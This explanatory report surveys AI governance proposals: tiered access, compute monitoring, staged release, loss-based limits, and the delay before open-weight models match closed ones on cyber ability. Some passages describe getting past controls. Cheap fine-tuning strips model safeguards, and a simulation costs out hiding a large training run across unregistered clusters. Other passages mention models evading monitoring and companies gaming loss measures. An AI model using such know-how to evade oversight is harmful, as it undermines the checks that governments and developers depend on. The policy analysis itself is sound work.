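*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three levels of access, with stricter checks for more capable models. Students and the public could use simple teaching models anonymously and download the weights. Researchers and businesses would have to register and identify themselves to use stronger models. Only vetted organisations could use the strongest models, and the host would log what they did. An independent body would assign each model to a level based on its ability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record. If these pointed to different levels, the strictest would apply.

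Identity checks help only if they are hard to fool. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in distillation campaigns. Stricter checks would stop more of these accounts, but honest customers would have to hand over documents and give up anonymity.

Cloud companies could check the customers who rent their chips. Ansari describes a scheme in which a provider verifies a customer's owners, key staff and purpose, then counts the chip-hours the customer uses. The provider gets a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold, and never has to look at the customer's data or code. A customer can avoid the warning by splitting the work among several providers, so the scheme works well only if providers share their counts.

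A developer can also release a model in stages. Nearly 200 trusted partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Paying users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex got it next. Customers who wanted to build the model into their own software had to wait while OpenAI added cybersecurity safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). OpenAI could have stopped the rollout at any stage if something had gone wrong, an option a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights.

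### Closing a fine-tuning service

Letting customers fine-tune a closed model brings back some of the risk of open weights. Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than $0.20.

OpenAI is now closing the self-serve version of that service. OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date | Who can no longer start a training job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there |
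| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI shuts down its base model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes either one on the last possible day will normally be able to use the result for just over a week.

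OpenAI's public timetable doesn't explain the closure. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better, and that writing a good prompt is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. The quoted text doesn't mention safety. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells tools for managing AI models without retraining them, so Tessl benefits if customers accept OpenAI's explanation.

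The closure will end cheap tampering through this service. But Sawers notes that customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's, and anyone can fine-tune open-weight models.

Some customers say prompts can't replace the fine-tuning they are losing. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one customer who creates characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 says that prompts and retrieved documents don't give a consistent personality. Another wants accurate answers for a specialised profession. These customers can move to an open-weight model, but then OpenAI will have no control over what they do with it.

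### Watching the chips

Governments could also monitor the hardware that developers use to train models. The methods Ansari reviews range from ones that already work to ones that need years of research.

Software can recognise AI training from how a cluster uses power, memory and its network. In one set of tests it was 95 percent accurate across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on developers who deliberately disguise their work. Electricity meters are a cruder tool. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 150 kilowatts on average. A meter can show that much power going into a building, but weather simulations and other scientific computing also use a lot of power. Ansari found no published figures on how often this method would raise false alarms.

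The most ambitious method is to make chips count their own operations and stop at a licensed limit. One design adds up to 10,000 small security circuits to each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The H100 already has operation counters, but they are designed for finding faults and would be easy to tamper with. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure meters, and that enough of the new chips would come into use only after another four years.

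None of these methods would catch ordinary fine-tuning, and most proposals aren't designed to. The strictest proposal considered in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) is a treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues that would ban pretraining above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP, and monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 1/2,400 of the level where monitoring would start.

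### Can a developer hide a large run by splitting it up?

The proposed treaty would also require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested whether a rich developer could avoid registration by spreading a large training run over many smaller clusters.

In an ordinary training run, chips exchange results after every step, over connections that carry at least 400 gigabits a second. The DiLoCo method needs much less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites average their changes. Compressing the changes reduces the traffic further. Rahman assumed connections of only 100 megabits a second, about the speed of home broadband, and allowed the developer up to two years.

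Splitting a run wastes computing power in two ways:

effective compute = operations performed × η

quality-adjusted compute = effective compute × χ

Here η is the share left after losses from averaging copies that have drifted apart, and from compression. The second factor, χ, allows for the limited memory at each site. The developer has to train a smaller model on more text than would be ideal, so the finished model is worse than the number of operations suggests. Rahman's simulation gave these results:

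| Effective compute | Hidden sites | Cost of hardware | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first row slightly overshoots its target because two sites are more than enough.

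A well-funded start-up could secretly exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and perhaps the EU's 10^25. Exceeding California's 10^26 would be far harder. The last row costs about 2,400 times as much as the first but provides only 16 times the quality-adjusted compute. Someone would also have to buy, install and maintain about 75,000 H100s at thousands of sites without anyone reporting it.

That protection weakens as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. By Rahman's figures, seven hidden sites costing $6.3 million could then supply that compute, though the run might take another two years.

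These results come from a simulation that extends published experiments to much larger scales. Rahman says its assumptions mostly understate how well split runs would work. A recent experiment supports this because its developers compressed the traffic 146-fold with little loss, while the simulator originally assumed 16-fold compression.

Rahman recommends limiting the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed. A site needs enough memory to hold its copy or share of the model, so a memory limit would make hidden runs much less efficient. Investigators could also track chip sales, examine company accounts and encourage whistleblowers. Barnett adds that internet providers could look for the regular bursts of data that linked sites exchange, although a skilled developer might disguise them.

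### Preventing a model or containing it

Barnett thinks governments should concentrate on training because it is much easier to prevent a dangerous model than to contain one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. To contain a dangerous model, governments would have to find and monitor even small clusters and check what people were using them for.

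Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem either. The weights of a top open-weight model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted every copy it knew of still couldn't prove to a rival that none remained. If the model could do AI research, its owner could also use it to find better training methods, which would weaken the limits on training.

Cheap post-training strengthens Barnett's argument. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, substantially help build a model that could, or be modified to do either. By that definition, refusals don't make a model safe if a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning can remove them.

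A small cluster can run a large model. Kimi K3, for example, takes up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits per weight. Sixteen of Nvidia's GH200 chips, which is within the treaty's limit for unregistered clusters, have up to 2.3 terabytes of memory. K3 isn't catastrophically dangerous in Barnett's sense, but the same hardware could run a model of the same size that was.

Prevention is difficult because governments have to act before anyone has the model. Developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, so a strict limit might block many harmless models to stop one dangerous one. Barnett accepts that nobody may recognise the point of no return, and takes that as a reason for caution. A government that thinks catastrophe unlikely could draw the opposite conclusion.

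### Controls on running models

Governments can regulate how companies run models as well as how they train them. One reason to do so is that a model can often do more with extra computing power when it answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that needs a 10^26 FLOP training run if the model answers in one attempt, but only a 10^24 FLOP run if it can make many attempts or reason for longer. The main laws that set compute thresholds don't count this extra computing power.

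Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models. Major companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them, but this does not show that it would withstand a determined opponent. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

Fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, but identity checks and filters that the hosting company runs separately can keep working as long as the model stays on that company's computers.

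Monitoring use also intrudes on people's privacy more than monitoring training does, because a record of use can contain a person's medical questions or business plans, while a training record shows that a company used a lot of chips. Hosts process too many requests, many of them automated, to examine each one the way a cloud company can examine a few large customers.

### Rules based on companies and abilities

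A law can regulate the companies that build the most advanced models instead of counting the compute behind each model. California partly does this with its $500 million revenue test. A rule based only on the company would also cover Anthropic's models below 10^26 FLOP, and the company couldn't avoid it by training more efficiently or relying more on post-training. But it would miss small companies, individuals who alter open-weight models, and foreign developers outside its jurisdiction.

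Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would combine this approach with tests of what models can do. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that Hassabis modelled it on FINRA, the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Leading companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and the government could make the system compulsory once it worked well. The tests would help decide which models counted as "frontier".

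Testing a model's abilities addresses the danger more directly than measuring compute or revenue. *MAIAM* recommends using training compute only to set a minimum level of control, and relying mainly on tests for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber abilities. These tests cost more than counting operations, and can miss abilities that the testers don't know how to bring out. Tests of an open-weight model also have to include harmful fine-tuning.

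These tests need a finished model, so they can stop its release but not its creation. If Barnett is right about containment, the most dangerous models need a rule that applies before they are finished.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure that developers can take at the end of pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies compare models by how well they predict text. To do this, a developer takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability *p* that it gives to each actual next token. For *N* tokens,

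loss = −[ log p(token 1) + … + log p(token N) ] / N

perplexity = exp(loss)

Better models have lower perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25 percent has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step. As Kaplan summarises the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

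Loss has an advantage over compute because it measures what pretraining achieved rather than how much computation it used. If a better method lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model still counts as equally advanced when measured by loss, but a compute threshold would have to fall tenfold to cover it.

Pachocki published results for 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Models now improve about as much in one year as they previously did in seven, so companies would reach each new limit much sooner than the older figures suggested. OpenAI measured these results on its own private code, so companies would need to agree on a shared test text before setting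 a common limit.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and three objections. The first is that loss ignores everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples, all of them OpenAI models:

| Comparison | Loss | Anthropic's overall ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
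| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5 is better | 137 and 149 |

A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

The second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways their developers don't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

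The first objection is the strongest, and it also applies to cheaper post-training, because fine-tuning and distillation can improve a model without affecting the loss measured before they began. But Pachocki never suggested using loss alone, so the two scientists disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

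Kaplan thinks these measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Neither plan would bind a developer such as Moonshot unless it chose to join or its government required it to.

### What a delay can achieve

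Most of these controls can only delay the spread of an ability. A delay can still be useful because the biggest spenders will usually discover a new danger first, which gives everyone else some warning. This follows from Pilz, Heim and Brown's model of falling costs, in which better efficiency spreads existing abilities but also lets the biggest spenders reach more advanced ones.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the period before others catch up an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Toner argues that governments should use this buffer to build defences, because trying to keep an ability scarce forever would require increasingly intrusive control over computing.

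In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its first measurement of this period for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched open-weight models with the earlier closed models that performed about as well:

| Open-weight model | Test | Similar closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
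| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

During most of 2025, the institute had measured delays of 6 to 10 months. It considers the network attacks weaker evidence, because it had fewer of them and a model may get stuck because of poor planning rather than a lack of cyber skill. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true delay may be slightly shorter.

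However, the comparison covers only abilities that closed models had reached by February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that the institute had seen, and open-weight models may take longer to match those. Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 in October was six to seven months, so the delay hasn't clearly continued to shrink.

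### A worked example

Suppose that a software company gets a new closed model on its release day and uses it to search 1,000 programs for flaws. It spends three weeks confirming the results and finds 600 serious flaws. Its engineers can then fix 30 a week, so

flaws fixed = 30 × (weeks before an equal open-weight model appears − 3)

up to a maximum of 600. Four months is about 17 weeks, and seven months is about 30.

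| Situation | Weeks left for repairs | Fixed in time | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-month delay | 14 | 420 | 180 |
| 4-month delay, with access a month before release | 18 | 540 | 60 |
| 7-month delay | 27 | 600 | 0 |
| 7-month delay, but the company waits 4 months for access | 10 | 300 | 300 |

The search is cheap. AISI found that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If each program needs one such run, the company pays $85,000. An attacker who runs the same search later would pay about $46,000 with GLM-5.2, or $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The repairs take most of the time, so hiring more engineers helps as much as a longer delay. If the company could fix 43 flaws a week, four months would be enough.

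The real outcome would probably be worse, because a repair protects customers only after they install it. Every flaw also counts equally in this example, but a sensible company would fix the most dangerous first.

The last row of the table shows the danger of restricting access too tightly. A company outside the trusted group loses much of the time that the restriction was supposed to give it. If open-weight models caught up in four months, that company would have no time left. Staged release therefore works best when the first stage includes the people who maintain widely used software, not just large customers.

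### The cost to legitimate users

A delay also harms legitimate users. AISI says people may prefer open-weight models because they can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw it. Some of AISI's own safety research also needs access to weights. *MAIAM* adds that open weights help people who work in languages that large companies neglect. The Cantonese project, for example, used Alibaba's models.

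On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A business with 10,000 such tasks a month would save about $122,000 a month by switching, so a five-month wait for the open-weight model would cost it about $611,000. Thousands of businesses might be in that position. The benefit of the delay depends on how many attacks it prevents, which is much harder to estimate.

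The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models similarly took access away from foreign customers, many of whom could have been using the models for defence. Customers who can't pass an identity check, perhaps because they lack the required documents or live in an excluded country, lose access for much longer.

A narrower control would spare most of these people. The host of a closed model can refuse dangerous cyber requests and still answer questions about medicine or Cantonese grammar. But users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, and nobody has shown how to leave out only the dangerous cyber knowledge, so its developer can reliably delay that ability only by holding back the whole model.
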